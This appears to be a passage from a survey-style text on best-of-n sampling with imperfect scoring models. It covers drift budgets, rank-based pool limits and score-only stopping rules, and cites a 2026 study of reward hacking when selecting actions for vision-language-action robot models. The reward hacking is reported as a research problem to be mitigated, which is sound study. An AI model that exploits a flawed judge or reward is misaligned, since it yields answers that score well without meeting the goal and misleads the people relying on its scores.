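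The gains can be smaller when the goal has several parts. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft selection among 75 candidate actions for models that control robots from images and written instructions. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every type of judging error, and the paper calls the benefit modest.

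Limiting n also limits how far the selected answers can drift from ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues state their guarantee for best-of-n this way, with n at most e^ε for a drift budget of ε. A budget of 3.2 allows about 25 candidates, which happens to be the best number for Student's t error in the running example, but a developer would need other information to choose 3.2.

Other recent methods differ in the data they need. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a labelled sample to estimate the expected goal at each rank of the score, and limits the pool when the estimate indicates a decline. The method uses only ranks, so stretching the score's scale doesn't affect it. The paper contrasts this with the method of Hsu and colleagues, who use the estimated tail of the scores, without labels, to decide how cautious to be.

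*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) also offers a stopping rule that uses scores alone. The rule is meant for cases where right and wrong answers form two separate groups of scores. The paper leaves open what happens when wrong answers score higher on average, which the rule can't detect because scores without labels don't show which group is right.
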